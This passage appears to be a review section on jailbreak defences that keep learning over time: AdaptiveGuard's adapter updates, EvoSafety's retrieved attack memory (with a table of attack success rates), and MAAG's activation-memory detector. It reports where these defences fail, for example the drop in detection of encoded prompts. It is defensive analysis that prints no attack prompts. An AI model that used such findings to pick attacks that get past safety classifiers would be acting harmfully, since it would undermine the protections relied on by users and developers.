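*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) teaches its classifier each new jailbreak by training a small set of added weights. In tests after every update, the classifier maintained its performance on the kind of data it had originally learned, which is good evidence that the updates did not damage its original training. Checking whether it also retained the jailbreaks it learned in earlier updates would require testing the final version on each of them.

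Training time and privacy are better reasons than storage to keep a replay buffer small. Storage is rarely a reason to discard old prompts, because a prompt of a thousand characters takes about a kilobyte, so a million of them fit in a gigabyte.

### Memories consulted at use

A defence can also store earlier attacks and look them up when a prompt arrives, instead of training on them again. Adding an entry changes no weights, so it cannot overwrite what the model has learned. Old entries can still become less useful if the system retrieves only a few at a time and newer ones displace them from the results.

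*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoSafety, a system of this kind. For each incoming prompt, EvoSafety retrieves the two most similar attacks from its memory, and a small helper model uses them to write a short safety instruction. In Steer mode, the system puts this instruction in front of the prompt and the main model answers. Only Guard mode is a classifier, as it blocks the prompt if the instruction would be likely to cause a refusal.

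The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in Steer mode against main models with 4, 8 and 70 billion parameters. "Familiar" attacks use methods that contributed to EvoSafety's training.

| Memory | Familiar attacks (4B / 8B / 70B) | New attack (4B / 8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.56 / 7.88 / 9.87 | not given |
| Original | 13.25 / 2.38 / 3.80 | 14.76 / 17.93 / 21.66 |
| Expanded | 13.43 / 1.40 / 4.04 | 4.27 / 12.35 / 19.93 |

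Removing the memory roughly doubled the average success of familiar attacks. Adding entries to it without any training improved the defence against a new attack, especially on the smallest model. It barely changed the results for familiar attacks, so the new entries did not noticeably interfere with the old ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the additions only as "current adversarial prompts". If these included the test prompts or close copies, the system could have looked them up, and the gain would overstate its resistance to new wording.

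They also tried further training on newly collected attack methods. On the largest model, this cut the success rate of those methods from 12.54% to 2.31%, while the success rate of familiar methods changed by no more than half a percentage point on any of the three models. There was no sign of forgetting, although a single update is a short test.

*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes MAAG, a classifier that stores a language model's internal activations instead of the text of its prompts. MAAG compares the activations from a new prompt with those stored for earlier attacks and harmless prompts, and chooses the closer group. Two further models then simulate and review a response to check the verdict, and the system adds the result to its memory.

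Detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when the memory could grow and stayed flat when it couldn't. With the same reviewing model, consulting the memory raised detection of one prompt-rewriting attack from 57% to 76% but lowered detection of encoded prompts from 88% to 60%. Averaged over six attacks, detection was 70.8% without the memory and 69.5% with it, which does not support Leng and colleagues' claim that the memory stage is indispensable.

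The numbers stored in MAAG's memory depend on the model that produced them, so unlike stored prompts, they can go out of date if a developer retrains or replaces that model. Stored feature averages have a similar problem when an image network's earlier layers change. The developer could run the old prompts through the new model to produce fresh numbers, but only if they had kept the prompts.
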